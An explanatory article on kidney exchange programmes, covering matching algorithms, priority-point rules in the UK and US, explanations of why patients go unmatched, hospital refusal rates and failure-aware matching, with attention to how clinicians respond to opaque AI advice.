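# AI decision support in kidney exchange and how clinicians respond to advice they cannot inspect

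## What kidney exchange is and where clinicians decide

Kidney exchange, also called kidney paired donation, lets patients with kidney failure swap living donors. Each patient has a willing donor, usually a relative or friend, whose kidney the patient's body would probably reject. If that donor suits a second patient, and the second patient's donor suits the first, both patients can have a transplant.

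van de Laar, de Heus and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs*, trace the idea to the surgeon Felix Rapaport, who proposed it in 1986. South Korea started the first programme in 1991 and the Netherlands the first national one in 2003. In the early years doctors looked for swaps by hand. Quartz described in 2018 how the American kidney specialist Michael Rees took crates of patient files home one night in 2000, compared them for hours and found no match, then wrote a simple matching program with his father, a computer scientist.

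Software now compares registered donors with registered patients and produces a set of proposed transplants, which clinicians at the hospitals involved accept or refuse. Researchers have suggested adding artificial intelligence, for instance to predict how long a kidney will last or whether a proposed transplant will not go ahead. How much that would help depends on how clinicians respond to advice when they cannot check the reasons for it.

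Kidney exchange provides few transplants relative to the need. About 94,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and there were 6,521 living donations in 2025, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Lentine, Smith and colleagues' *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* lists 6,419 living-donor kidney transplants in 2024, of which 23.4%, or roughly 1,500, came through exchanges. The National Kidney Registry, the largest of several American exchanges, claims 1,744 transplants that year. That is more than the federal figure for all exchanges nationwide, so the registry presumably counts some transplants that the federal data classify differently.

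The United Kingdom has a single national exchange scheme, run by NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT). Exchanges accounted for 164 of the country's 874 adult living-donor transplants in the year to March 2025, according to NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025). *Innovative strategies in kidney paired donation* (AlMeshari, Broering and colleagues, 2026) reports 135 exchange transplants at a single hospital in Riyadh in 2024.

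### Why a willing donor may be unsuitable

Blood group is the simpler obstacle. Red blood cells and the lining of a kidney's blood vessels may carry a marker called A, one called B, both, or neither (group O). People have antibodies against the markers they lack, so a group O patient needs a group O donor, while a group O kidney suits patients of any group. This makes O patients hard to match. NHSBT found that between April 2021 and March 2025, 31% of registered pairs with a group O patient and a group A donor got a transplant through the scheme, compared with 72% of pairs with a group A patient and a group O donor.

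The other obstacle is tissue type. Human leucocyte antigens (HLA) are proteins on the surface of cells that vary greatly from person to person. Patients can acquire antibodies against other people's HLA from a pregnancy, a blood transfusion or an earlier transplant. Patients with these antibodies are called "sensitised". Laboratories express sensitisation as the percentage of donors in a reference population against whom the patient has antibodies. American hospitals call this figure the calculated panel reactive antibody, or cPRA. In the same British data, 57% of patients with a figure below 10% received a transplant through the scheme, compared with three of the 96 patients at 100%.

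A pair is a patient and the donor who is willing to give on that patient's behalf. British match runs between April 2019 and March 2025 included 1,897 pairs, of which 742 were incompatible by blood group, 664 by HLA and 205 by both. The remaining 286 were compatible. Compatible pairs may join in the hope of a closer tissue match or a younger donor, and they help everyone else by bringing in group O donors who would otherwise have given directly to their own patients.

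### Cycles and chains

The simplest exchange is a two-way cycle, in which donor 1 gives to patient 2 and donor 2 gives to patient 1. A three-way cycle adds a third donor-patient pair. *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil* describes the country's first such case, in which donor 1 matched patient 2, donor 2 matched patient 3, and donor 3 matched patient 1. No two of those pairs needed to be able to swap directly, so longer cycles can reach patients whom two-way swaps cannot.

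A cycle can break down if its operations happen on different days. If donor 1 gives on Monday and donor 2 withdraws on Tuesday, patient 1 has no kidney and no longer has a donor to offer in exchange. Hospitals therefore prefer to operate on all the donors in a cycle at the same time, which limits how long a cycle can be.

A chain avoids the problem. It begins with an altruistic donor, who has no particular patient in mind and gives to the first patient in the chain. That patient's donor gives to the next patient, and so on, until the last donor gives to somebody on the ordinary waiting list. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one, so if a donor withdraws, patients further down miss their planned transplants, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. Some American chains stop at a "bridge donor", who waits and starts a new segment after a later match run.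 British chains are short, with two or three transplants including the one to the waiting list, according to NHSBT's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme*. Even so, chains produced 518 of the scheme's 810 transplants between April 2021 and March 2025.

### One exchange, from registration to surgery

The order of events is much the same everywhere, though the rules differ. The British details below come from NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026. The American details come from *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* (2022) by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes American transplant policy. That document set the rules of the US national pilot programme from February 2023.

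The process begins with registration, when the hospital examines the donor, types the tissue of both people and measures the patient's antibodies. Clinicians judge whether the donor can safely lose a kidney, whether the patient can withstand the operation, and which antibodies are strong enough to rule a donor out. The antibody judgement depends partly on where the hospital chooses to set its thresholds. The Riyadh team counts an antibody towards a patient's sensitisation once its reading passes 1,000 on the laboratory's fluorescence scale, but for patients with a cPRA above 80% it accepts readings of up to 4,000, 5,000 or 20,000, depending on the protein. A hospital that sets different thresholds gives the software a different set of possible transplants.

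Hospitals next set acceptance criteria, which are limits on the donors they would consider. British hospitals must state a maximum donor age for each patient and, where they have a preference, a grade of tissue match. They confirm any additional criteria before every run, after talking to the patient. For donors with a complication such as an extra renal artery, treated high blood pressure or a past cancer, NHSBT performs a preliminary run so that hospitals can rule out unsuitable matches in advance. Asking a hospital before the match run whether it would accept a particular donor is called pre-screening. OPTN (2015) introduced a version of pre-screening for patients with a cPRA of 90% or more. Clinical decisions at this stage do little harm to the other pairs, because no exchange depends on them yet.

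The next step is the match run, which Britain holds four times a year. Riyadh holds one when its pool reaches 50 incompatible pairs, and again whenever the pool changes significantly. The software finds the possible cycles and chains and selects the best combination by rules the programme has fixed in advance. Clinicians don't intervene in this selection in Britain, but they do in some other countries. Spain and Italy often have clinicians choose from a ranked list of solutions, according to van de Laar and colleagues, and in some European programmes a review committee can override the result. The Riyadh software can either return a single optimal set or list every feasible combination for a person to choose from.

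Each transplant in the chosen set becomes a match offer to the hospitals involved. Under the 2023 American rules, a hospital gave a preliminary answer within two business days. Under an older manual from UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the programme under contract, silence counted as a refusal. If every hospital in the exchange accepted provisionally, the patient's team then studied the donor's records and could ask for more.

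The clinician's decision is most visible in this review. The doctor has to judge whether the donor's kidney function, anatomy, age and medical history are good enough for the patient, given what the patient might get by waiting. Hospitals record the outcome on OPTN's *Kidney Paired Donation Match Offer Management* form, which requires a primary reason for a refusal and has room for a secondary one. Patients and donors can also decline, and a donor may withdraw at any time for any reason.

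The next step is a crossmatch, which in Britain takes place within 7 to 14 days of the run's results. The laboratory mixes the patient's serum with the donor's cells to see whether antibodies bind to them. This checks the software's prediction of compatibility, which was based on lists of antibodies and antigens. A positive result usually ends the match, but the Riyadh team went ahead with 23 transplants in 2024 despite a positive crossmatch, because the reaction fell below a limit it had set for highly sensitised patients. In the Brazilian cycle, one patient had a measurable antibody against the new donor, but the crossmatch was negative and the doctors judged the risk acceptable.

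The final step is surgery. Under British policy, donor operations should preferably be simultaneous but can be up to 14 days apart, or longer with special approval. Patients matched in the April run can expect surgery in June or early July, according to Leeds Teaching Hospitals' *What to expect from the UKLKSS at Leeds Renal Unit*. Surgeons may still find on the day that they cannot implant a kidney. If a donor has given a kidney and their own patient is left without a transplant, Britain moves that patient up the list for other kidneys. The American pilot required hospitals to warn donors that its remedy for such patients did not include extra priority on the deceased-donor list.

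### Match offers and deceased-donor offers

Most experiments on transplant clinicians and predictive software concern deceased-donor offers rather than kidney exchange. In these offers, a hospital is offered a kidney from someone who has died and must quickly decide whether to accept it for a waiting patient. In both settings, a clinician looks at the record of a donor somebody else has selected and decides whether one patient should take this kidney or wait for another that may never come. Hospitals probably also face some of the same pressures in both. The American Society of Nephrology argues that because most American transplant programmes already exceed 90% survival at one year, a small and clinically unimportant dip can damage a programme's standing, and that some programmes turn down organs for this reason.

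Kidneys from deceased donors vary more than those from living donors, whom hospitals examine for months and reject if there is doubt. In 2024, American hospitals did not use 29.3% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors. The share was 69.5% among kidneys scoring 85% or more on the kidney donor profile index, which ranks deceased donors by how long their kidneys are expected to last. Lentine and colleagues also report that 63.6% of transplanted kidneys in that worst band were still working after five years, compared with 85.1% in the best band. A prediction of kidney survival is therefore much more useful for comparing deceased donors than living ones, and a clinician might reasonably give it more weight there.

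Clinicians also have days to review a match offer, and the living donor can be tested again. A deceased donor's kidney, however, keeps for perhaps 24 to 36 hours after recovery, so a doctor may have to answer at night with only the information in the file.

The largest difference between deceased-donor allocation and kidney exchange is who loses out when a doctor refuses a kidney. Deceased-donor kidneys are offered down a ranked list, and OPTN (2024) provides for backup offers to lower-ranked patients while the kidney is still held for a higher-ranked one. If one hospital refuses, another patient may benefit. In a three-way exchange cycle, a single refusal can stop three transplants, two of them for patients the refusing doctor has never met. An experiment on deceased-donor offers can show how a transplant clinician weighs a prediction about a kidney, but it leaves out this dependence on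 other hospitals.

### Advice that clinicians cannot inspect

Decision support is software that gives clinicians a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Even when the software is fairly accurate, clinicians can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, including when the advice is wrong. For example, a doctor might accept a kidney because it has a good score and overlook a warning in the donor's notes. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting correct advice, such as turning down a kidney that the software correctly scored as good.

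Both are harder to avoid with opaque advice, meaning advice whose grounds the clinician cannot check. The grounds may be hidden because a company or registry keeps its method private. They may be open but too complex to follow, as in a model that combines hundreds of small decision rules, none of which means much alone. They may also be clear but take an hour to read when the doctor has ten minutes, a problem that is not specific to AI.

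By this definition, today's exchanges are already somewhat opaque. They use rule-based optimisation: people specify what counts as a possible transplant and which combinations are better, and the software searches for the best one. It does not learn from past cases. Yet van de Laar and colleagues note that the large American exchanges do not consistently publish detailed specifications. Even where the rules are public, as in Britain, a doctor who receives one match offer cannot verify by hand that it belongs to the best set for the whole pool. This may do little harm, because the match run determines what is best for the pool under the agreed rules, while the doctor decides whether one kidney suits one patient. A learned prediction that this kidney will last eleven years, or that this patient should wait, would bear on the doctor's decision.

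Kidney exchange programmes barely use such predictions yet. The closest tool in use is a statistical score for living donors, the Living Kidney Donor Profile Index, which the Riyadh team uses when it looks for a better donor for a compatible pair. It is a fixed formula whose inputs a clinician can see. Machine learning is at an earlier stage. Van de Laar and colleagues cite a single-centre study by Alowidi and colleagues, whose model sorted donors and patients into compatibility categories with high accuracy. But those categories came from rules, so the model mostly reproduced what the rules already gave. Nobody has yet shown that it improves on existing matching in a real exchange.

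Other uses remain proposals. *Reasons for Match Offer Refusals and Efforts to Reduce Them* (Leishman, Stewart and colleagues) mentions matching that accounts for the chance of failure, and researchers have trained an algorithm on the public's choices about who should get a kidney first. Interest is broader elsewhere in transplantation. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) lists organ matching and survival prediction among the topics discussed, along with speakers' worries about data quality and whether models work outside the hospitals that built them.

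No published study appears to have recorded how clinicians respond to opaque AI advice in a running kidney exchange, so the evidence has to come from exchange records and related settings. Exchange records contain real decisions that affected other pairs, but the clinicians who made them had no AI prediction. Transplant clinicians do see predictions in experiments on deceased-donor offers, but those offers differ from exchange offers in time, kidney quality and consequences, as already described. Research in other fields of medicine gives the most direct evidence on automation bias, because investigators can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it. But those doctors are usually reading a scan or making a diagnosis, and their answer does not decide whether a stranger's transplant at another hospital goes ahead.

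## How the matching algorithm chooses exchanges

A match run starts from a list of possible transplants that meet the compatibility rules and the hospitals' acceptance criteria. A British run yields between 2,000 and 5,000 of these, according to an NHSBT presentation. They cannot all go ahead, because each donor has only one kidney to give and normally gives it only if their own patient receives one. The algorithm has to choose, from the many sets of transplants that could go ahead together, the set that ranks highest under the programme's rules.

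### A pool of six pairs

Researchers represent the pool as a compatibility graph. Each point is a patient-donor pair, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A cycle of swaps is a closed loop of arrows. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) describe how to include altruistic donors in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. The software gives each altruistic donor an imaginary patient who can accept any kidney but does not need one, so that a chain becomes a loop that closes at the imaginary patient.

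This example uses an invented pool of six patient-donor pairs. Everyone in it is blood group O, so compatibility depends only on tissue-type antibodies, and no donor is compatible with their own patient.

| Donor | Patients the donor could give to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 6 |
| 6 | 5 |

The arrows form four loops. Pairs 1 and 2 can swap, as can pairs 4 and 5, and pairs 5 and 6. In the fourth loop, a three-way cycle, donor 2 gives to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 4, and donor 4 to patient 2.

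A clinician looking after patient 1 would see a good swap with pair 2, but that swap uses up pair 2 and so rules out the three-way cycle between pairs 2, 3 and 4. That leaves room for at most one more swap, for a total of four transplants. Leaving out pair 1 allows five, through the 2–3–4 cycle and the 5–6 swap. Six is impossible because patients 1 and 3 can each receive only from donor 2. A programme that maximises transplants will therefore leave out patient 1, although nothing is medically wrong with the swap.

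### The integer programme

With six pairs this is easy to see. For larger pools the software solves an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $C$ be the set of all permitted cycles and chains. For each exchange $c$ in $C$, the variable $x_c$ is 1 if the software selects the exchange and 0 if it does not. Each possible transplant has a weight, and $w_c$ is the sum of the weights in exchange $c$. The problem, in the form that Freedman and colleagues use, is

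$$\max \sum_{c \in C} w_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \,:\, v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair or altruistic donor } v.$$

The constraint means that nobody takes part in more than one selected exchange. If every transplant in the six-pair pool has a weight of 1, the software maximises

$$2x_{12} + 3x_{234} + 2x_{45} + 2x_{56}$$

subject to $x_{12} + x_{234} \le 1$ for pair 2, $x_{234} + x_{45} \le 1$ for pair 4, and $x_{45} + x_{56} \le 1$ for pair 5. The other three pairs appear in only one exchange each, so their constraints change nothing. The best solution sets $x_{234}$ and $x_{56}$ to 1.

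### Why cycles are short and the search is hard

$C$ enforces the limit on cycle length by omitting longer cycles. The British and American national programmes both limit cycles to three pairs, mainly because all the operations need to happen at about the same time. Transplant professionals recommended in 2000 that all four operations in a two-way exchange take place simultaneously, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). A three-way cycle needs six operations. OPTN is slightly less strict and requires each donor operation in a cycle to start within 24 hours of the one before.

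Long cycles also fail more often, because one illness or one positive crossmatch can stop the whole cycle. If each transplant had an independent 90% chance of going ahead, a two-way swap would succeed 81% of the time, a three-way cycle 73%, and a six-way cycle 53%.

It is less clear how many transplants the cap prevents. *Practical Algorithms for Resource Allocation and Decision Making* (McElfresh, 2021) cites an estimate that cycles of unlimited length could raise the share of a random pool that gets transplants from 54% to 91%. It also cites theoretical work in which two-way and three-way cycles provide most of the gain. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Manlove and O'Malley, using real British data, found that allowing four-way cycles could still add transplants.

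The cap also makes the problem hard. If a programme allows only two-way swaps, the software has to choose as many non-overlapping links between pairs as possible, and fast methods for that have existed for decades. The problem is also easy with no cap. The software can assign one donor to each patient, treating anyone who stays out as assigned to their own donor. Any such assignment breaks up into loops, and without a cap every loop is acceptable. With a cap of three, the software must avoid assignments with longer loops. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm proved in 2007 that finding the largest number of transplants is NP-hard for any fixed cap of three or more. This means that no known method is fast on every large pool, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

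The number of possible exchanges also grows quickly with the size of the pool. If everyone in a pool of 200 pairs were compatible with everyone else, there would be 19,900 two-way swaps and about 2.6 million three-way cycles. Real pools have far fewer compatible matches, but *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020) still says people usually cannot solve the problem by hand.

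Abraham, Blum and Sandholm also built the first solver for large exchanges, and Freedman and colleagues built a similar one. The technique, called branch and price, avoids listing every cycle at the start:

1. The software takes a small selection of cycles and solves an easier version of the problem, in which it may select a fraction of a cycle.
2. This solution gives each pair a price, which tends to be high when valuable exchanges compete for that pair.
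3. The software looks for a cycle that is worth more than the prices of its pairs added together. If it finds one, it adds the cycle and solves the problem again.
4. When no such cycle remains, the software checks for fractions. If there are any, it splits the problem into cases, for example with and without a particular cycle, and solves each of them.

In the six-pair pool, one valid set of weights is 2 each for pairs 2 and 5, 1 for pair 3, and 0 for the rest. No exchange contains more transplants than the total weight of its pairs. Each pair can be in at most one exchange, so no selection can contain more transplants than the total weight of all the pairs, which is five.

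Sandholm developed the optimisation algorithm for the American national programme, according to OPTN, and computer scientists at the University of Glasgow developed the British one. Many alternatives now exist, and Barkel and colleagues timed 49 methods on 4,320 simulated pools. Exact methods all reach the same best total, so the choice among them matters little to a clinician unless several sets of exchanges tie for that total.

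### How weights express priorities

Software that only maximised the number of transplants could repeatedly pass over the same hard-to-match patients. Programmes therefore give some transplants more weight or add further rules. The British rules below have been in force since April 2026. The American rules are OPTN's from October 2024. HRSA's *Policies* (2025), the federal list of later updates, shows no change to the points up to November 2025.

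| | United Kingdom | United States (OPTN) |
|---|---|---|
| How the best set is chosen | Five criteria in a fixed order | Highest total points |
| Longest cycle | 3 transplants | 3 transplants |
| Longest chain | 3 transplants | No limit |
| Base points for any match | None | 100 |
| Patient's sensitisation | 0 to 50 points | 0 to 2,000 points |
| Waiting | 50 points for each earlier quarterly run | 0.07 points a day |
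| Tissue match | Up to 15 points | 10 points for no mismatch |
| Blood group | No points | Up to 100 for the patient's group and 500 for the paired donor's |
| Other points | 3 if the two donors' ages differ by less than 20 years | Includes 150 for a patient who was once a living donor and 100 for a child |

The American programme adds all the points into one total, so a high-priority patient can outweigh several others. A patient at 100% sensitisation gets as many points as someone would earn by waiting 78 years. A patient whose donor has already given a kidney, but who did not receive one, gets a million points, which in effect guarantees first place. Until October 2019, every patient at or above 80% sensitisation received the same 125 points, fewer than the 200 for a perfect tissue match. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) explains that the old points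 did not fully reflect how hard some pairs are to match.

British points matter much less because the software considers them last. NHSBT first maximises the number of "effective" two-way exchanges, which include both two-way exchanges and three-way exchanges that contain a workable two-way exchange as a fallback. Among tied selections, the software chooses those with the most transplants, then those with the fewest three-way exchanges, then those with the most fallbacks. Points decide only between selections that are still tied, so they can never reduce the number of transplants, though the preference for two-way exchanges can.

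The six-pair pool shows how much these choices matter. Suppose patients 2, 4 and 5 have sensitisation percentages in the sixties, patients 3 and 6 are in the low eighties, and everyone has just registered and earns no other special points. Under the American rules, a transplant for patient 2, 4 or 5 is worth 225 points, and one for patient 3 or 6 is worth 325. A transplant for patient 1 is worth 500 points at 94% sensitisation and 700 at 95%, because the scale jumps there.

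| Exchanges selected | Transplants | Effective two-way exchanges | US points, patient 1 at 94% | US points, patient 1 at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 4–5 | 4 | 2 | 1,175 | 1,375 |
| 1–2 and 5–6 | 4 | 2 | 1,275 | 1,475 |
| 2–3–4 and 5–6 | 5 | 1 | 1,325 | 1,325 |

The American programme leaves out patient 1 and arranges five transplants at 94%, but matches patient 1 and arranges four at 95%. The British programme would match patient 1 at either figure, because it prefers two separate swaps to a three-way cycle with no fallback. Other things being equal, it would choose the 5–6 swap over the 4–5 swap, because patient 6 is more sensitised than patient 4. According to Barkel and colleagues, Spain maximises the number of transplants first, so its rules would leave out patient 1.

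In the American case at 95%, giving priority to patient 1 means one fewer transplant in every five. Researchers call this proportional loss the price of fairness. It is usually much smaller in large pools. McElfresh puts it at 2/33, or about 6%, in a theoretical model without chains, and with many altruistic donors the loss falls towards zero. But he showed that some methods of giving priority can perform arbitrarily badly when cycles and chains are long.

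Weights can also reflect other aims. Glorie and colleagues tested a change to the Dutch rules that would maximise quality-adjusted life years instead of transplants. Barkel and colleagues report that this would reduce the number of transplants by at most one a year and significantly increase quality-adjusted life years. But the change would depend on predictions of how each patient would do. The proposals to learn priorities from the public's choices, or to allow for the chance of failure, would also work by adjusting the weights.

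### What a clinician can check

The rules of both national programmes are public, so a clinician with the relevant records could calculate the points for any proposed match by hand, but the software does not necessarily show them. When the points in the American programme changed, UNOS told users that the changes were "behind-the-scenes" and not visible to them.

It is also easy to check that a solution is valid. Anyone with the list of selected exchanges and the records behind it can confirm that no pair appears twice, no cycle is too long and every match meets the hospitals' criteria.

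Checking that the solution is the best one takes more information. In the six-pair pool, a list of possible exchanges and a set of prices are enough. In a real pool they may not be, and the checker would also need a record of the cases the software worked through, or would have to solve the problem again. A hospital that sees only the offers for its own patients cannot make this check.

The reason a particular pair was left out is the hardest thing to find, because it may have nothing to do with that pair. Suppose donor 3 could also give to patient 2. Pairs 2 and 3 could then swap on their own, so the 2–3–4 cycle would have a fallback and would count as an effective two-way exchange. The British programme would then select 2–3–4 and 5–6, for five transplants, and leave out patient 1. Patient 1's record, points and possible donors would be unchanged, so the clinician could not work out what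 had happened from that record or the published rules.

### Answering "why not my patient?"

A counterfactual explanation would help here. It states what would have had to be different for the result to change. The software can produce one by solving the problem again with one more condition, that a selected exchange must include patient 1:

$$\sum_{c \,:\, 1 \in c} x_c = 1.$$

The difference between the two totals is what it would cost to include the patient. In the American example at 94%, the hospital could receive this statement:

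> Patient 1 could have received a kidney from donor 2. The best selection that includes patient 1 scores 1,275 points, compared with 1,325 for the chosen selection. If patient 1 had been included, patients 3 and 4 would not have received transplants in this run. If patient 1's sensitisation had been 95%, patient 1 would have had a match.

A more useful version would tell the hospital what it could do. Suppose patient 1's hospital had turned down donor 3 in pre-screening because of a concern about age. The software could test what would have happened if the hospital had accepted the donor. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 could then have formed a three-way cycle. That cycle and the 5–6 swap would have scored 1,600 points together, and the algorithm would have chosen them. The hospital might want to reconsider donor 3 before the next run.

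The statement about 95% sensitisation is less helpful, and perhaps risky. Hospitals set their own antibody thresholds, so a hospital that knew its patient was one percentage point short might be tempted to list another weak antibody to raise the figure.

A patient may go unmatched despite having a compatible donor in the pool because no permitted cycle or chain includes them both. Extra points would not help this patient, who needs another donor or wider acceptance criteria. Other patients miss out because of a tie. Freedman and colleagues give an example with three pairs, two of which have the same blood groups and compete to swap with the third. Either swap gives two transplants, so the accurate explanation for a clinician is that the rules did not decide between the patients and the selection depended on details of the solver. According to Barkel and colleagues, Demeulemeester and colleagues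 showed that a standard solver does not return all equally good solutions with the same probability and proposed ways to make the selection fairer.

Published work on explaining individual kidney matches to clinicians is hard to find. Barkel and colleagues list programs that draw the compatibility graph and an optimal solution. These drawings would help someone who can see the whole pool, but they do not show what would have changed the chosen exchanges. Calculating that takes only one more run of the solver for each unmatched patient. Experiments on explanations would need to test whether clinicians make better decisions with the result.

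### How a learned model differs

Machine-learning models also have weights, but the word means something different there. In a neural network that predicts how long a kidney will last, the weights are numbers, perhaps many thousands of them, that training has adjusted to reduce errors on past cases. No committee chose them, and usually no single weight represents a factor such as waiting time or sensitisation. A clinician could not work out from the weights why the model predicted that a particular kidney would last eleven years.

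One can still ask a counterfactual question about a learned model, such as whether its prediction would change if the donor were ten years younger. The answer describes how the model behaves, but it does not show whether a prediction of eleven years is right. In the matching problem, by contrast, the agreed rules make a selection worth 1,325 points better than one worth 1,275.

Some proposals combine the two. Maximising transplants in every run can use up flexible donors who would be more valuable later. Dickerson and colleagues therefore used simulated match runs to learn a "potential" for each combination of blood groups, which is the expected value of that pair or altruistic donor to the exchange. The software subtracts these potentials from the number of transplants, so it tends to use a group O altruistic donor only when this lets several hard-to-match patients receive kidneys. Barkel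 and colleagues report that 20 potentials were enough to increase transplants significantly in simulations. A Canadian version with 80 potentials also improved waiting times and a measure of fairness.

A committee can still read and debate 20 numbers, and the counterfactual calculation still works. But part of the answer to "why not my patient?" would now be that a simulation assigned a high value to keeping a donor for later.

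In 2024, Pimenta et al. and Nau et al. used machine learning to select the exchanges. A clinician could check that such a selection was valid, but machine learning does not by itself guarantee that it is the best one. To find out how many transplants the selection had missed, the programme would have to run an exact solver on the same pool.

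## Refused offers and attempts to predict them

The matching algorithm values each set of exchanges as if every transplant in it will take place, but most do not. Hospitals in the American national pilot programme received 2,178 match offers for patients with paired donors between 2015 and 2019. *Impact of Pre-Screening on OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) reports that 206 of these offers (9.5%) led to a transplant. Hospitals refused 1,024 (47%) and accepted the other 948 (43.5%), which fell through because of a refusal elsewhere in the exchange. Only 18% of accepted offers led to a transplant.

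If software could predict refusals, it could choose exchanges that are more likely to go ahead. How much this would help depends on why hospitals refuse and how well their past decisions predict future ones.

### How often hospitals refuse, and why

The pilot did slightly worse in its early years. *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) reports that about 7% of offers led to a transplant between October 2010 and November 2012, and Leishman and colleagues put it at 8% in 2014. UNOS estimated that about 85% of its planned transplants failed in the 2019 fiscal year. The implied success rate of about 15% would be a clear improvement, unless the estimate counts offers differently. Later figures with the same breakdown are hard to find.

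Other American exchanges have lower refusal rates. Ashlagi and Roth (2021), in *Kidney Exchange*, give a rate of about 20% for the National Kidney Registry, and 25% to 35% for the pilot and the Alliance for Paired Donation, another multi-hospital exchange. Their figure for the pilot is well below 47%, probably because they count positive crossmatches separately, while Booker and colleagues include crossmatch problems among the refusals. At the pilot and the Alliance, more than 35% of crossmatches were positive for patients with sensitisation above 90%, compared with about 10% for other patients.

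In 2016 about 3,500 National Kidney Registry offers led to 399 transplants, or 11%, according to Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues' *Broken Chains and Reneging* (2017). Over one 25-month period, the registry's hospitals turned down only 454 of 3,180 offers and accepted 2,228, but 893 of the accepted offers belonged to chains that fell through before the laboratory crossmatch. Ashlagi and Roth believe that refusals are rare in countries with a single national programme because studies of those programmes do not report any, though this is weaker evidence than a count.

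Leishman and colleagues looked at the reasons for 160 refusals in the pilot between January and September 2014. Hospitals could give more than one reason.

- 34.4% involved the donor's age, medical history or another donor characteristic.
- 32.6% involved the crossmatch, often because the patient had antibodies against DQB or DPB, two of the HLA proteins.
- 21.9% involved the patient's own situation, most notably a competing offer from another exchange.

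A prediction of how long the kidney will last is relevant mainly to the first group, so even a perfect one would not prevent most of these refusals. Better antibody data would help with the second group. Competing offers are unrelated to the kidney's quality, and an exchange could foresee them only if it knew what other exchanges were offering.

Some donor-related refusals look avoidable. Ashlagi and Roth describe hospitals that kept rejecting donors for reasons they could have stated in advance. Surgeons understandably didn't state these reasons, because it takes time to assess a long list of donors, most of whom the patient will never be offered. Acceptance criteria save surgeons some of this work, but hospitals still refuse donors who meet every criterion.

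### Why one refusal costs other patients a transplant

Suppose a cycle involves $k$ hospitals, each treating one patient, and each hospital refuses its offer with probability $q$, independently of the others. The cycle goes ahead only if all of them accept, which happens with probability $(1-q)^k$. It then produces $k$ transplants, so the expected number is

$$k(1-q)^k.$$

A third pair adds a possible transplant but also another chance of refusal. If hospitals refuse each offer with probability $q$, a three-way cycle has more expected transplants than a two-way cycle when $3(1-q)^3 > 2(1-q)^2$, which simplifies to $q < 1/3$. If hospitals refuse 20% of offers, the expected number of transplants is 1.54 for a three-way cycle and 1.28 for a two-way cycle. If they refuse 40%, it is 0.65 for a three-way cycle and 0.72 for a two-way cycle.

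Chains lose less, because a refusal stops only the transplants that come after it. The first transplant needs one acceptance, the second needs two, and so on, so with $p = 1-q$ a chain of $k$ transplants produces on average

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^k.$$

A three-way cycle can also have a two-way fallback, as in the British rules. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025) calls this "internal recourse". After a failure, the software looks for the best smaller cycle unaffected by it. The table compares the four arrangements. The figures for the chain leave out the last donor's gift to the waiting list. The fallback needs one extra acceptance, for the kidney that completes the smaller swap.

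| Arrangement | Expected transplants, 20% refused | Expected transplants, 40% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way cycle | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Three-way cycle | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| Three-way cycle with a two-way fallback | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| Chain of three transplants | 1.95 | 1.18 |

A fallback makes the three-way cycle better than the two-way cycle at either refusal rate. This supports the British practice of counting three-way cycles that have a fallback alongside two-way exchanges.

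Each transplant in a chain goes ahead only if all the earlier ones do, so at a refusal rate of 40% the expected number of transplants cannot exceed 1.5, however long the chain. Some exchanges also cancel the whole chain after one refusal, which removes its advantage over a cycle.

The formulas are a simplification, because some offers are much more likely to fail than others, and they may also be too optimistic. With a refusal rate of 47%, about 15% of offers in three-way cycles and 28% in two-way cycles should end in a transplant, but only 9.5% of all offers in the pilot did. Long chains may explain part of the gap, since the fifth transplant in a chain would have only a 4% chance of going ahead.

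Most matches that fail do so before anyone has surgery. Cowan and colleagues reviewed the 344 chains that the National Kidney Registry started between 2008 and May 2016, and found that only 20 broke once under way. The most common causes were a donor developing a medical problem while waiting to give (eight cases), a donor deciding not to proceed (six) and a surgeon refusing the kidney (four). The donors' hospitals used all four refused kidneys, and every patient in a broken chain later received a transplant.

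### Matching that allows for failure

Failure-aware matching puts these probabilities into the match run. Dickerson and colleagues give each possible transplant $e$ a weight $w_e$ and a predicted chance $p_e$ of going ahead. In the integer programme, they replace the total weight of a cycle $c$ with its expected value:

$$u_c = \Big(\sum_{e \in c} w_e\Big)\prod_{e \in c} p_e.$$

A cycle can go ahead only if all of its transplants can, so the discount for possible failure has to apply to the cycle as a whole. A cycle of three transplants, each with a 60% chance of going ahead, has an expected value of 0.65 transplants (3 × 0.6³), whereas discounting each transplant separately would give 1.8. The formula for chains is similar, but it counts the transplants completed before the first failure.

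The change can affect who gets a match. In the six-pair pool from the previous section, the largest selection combines the 2–3–4 cycle with the 5–6 swap and leaves out patient 1. At a refusal rate of 20%, it yields an expected 2.82 transplants, compared with 2.56 for two separate swaps. At 40%, it yields 1.37 and the two swaps yield 1.44, so failure-aware software would match patient 1 and leave out patients 3 and 4.

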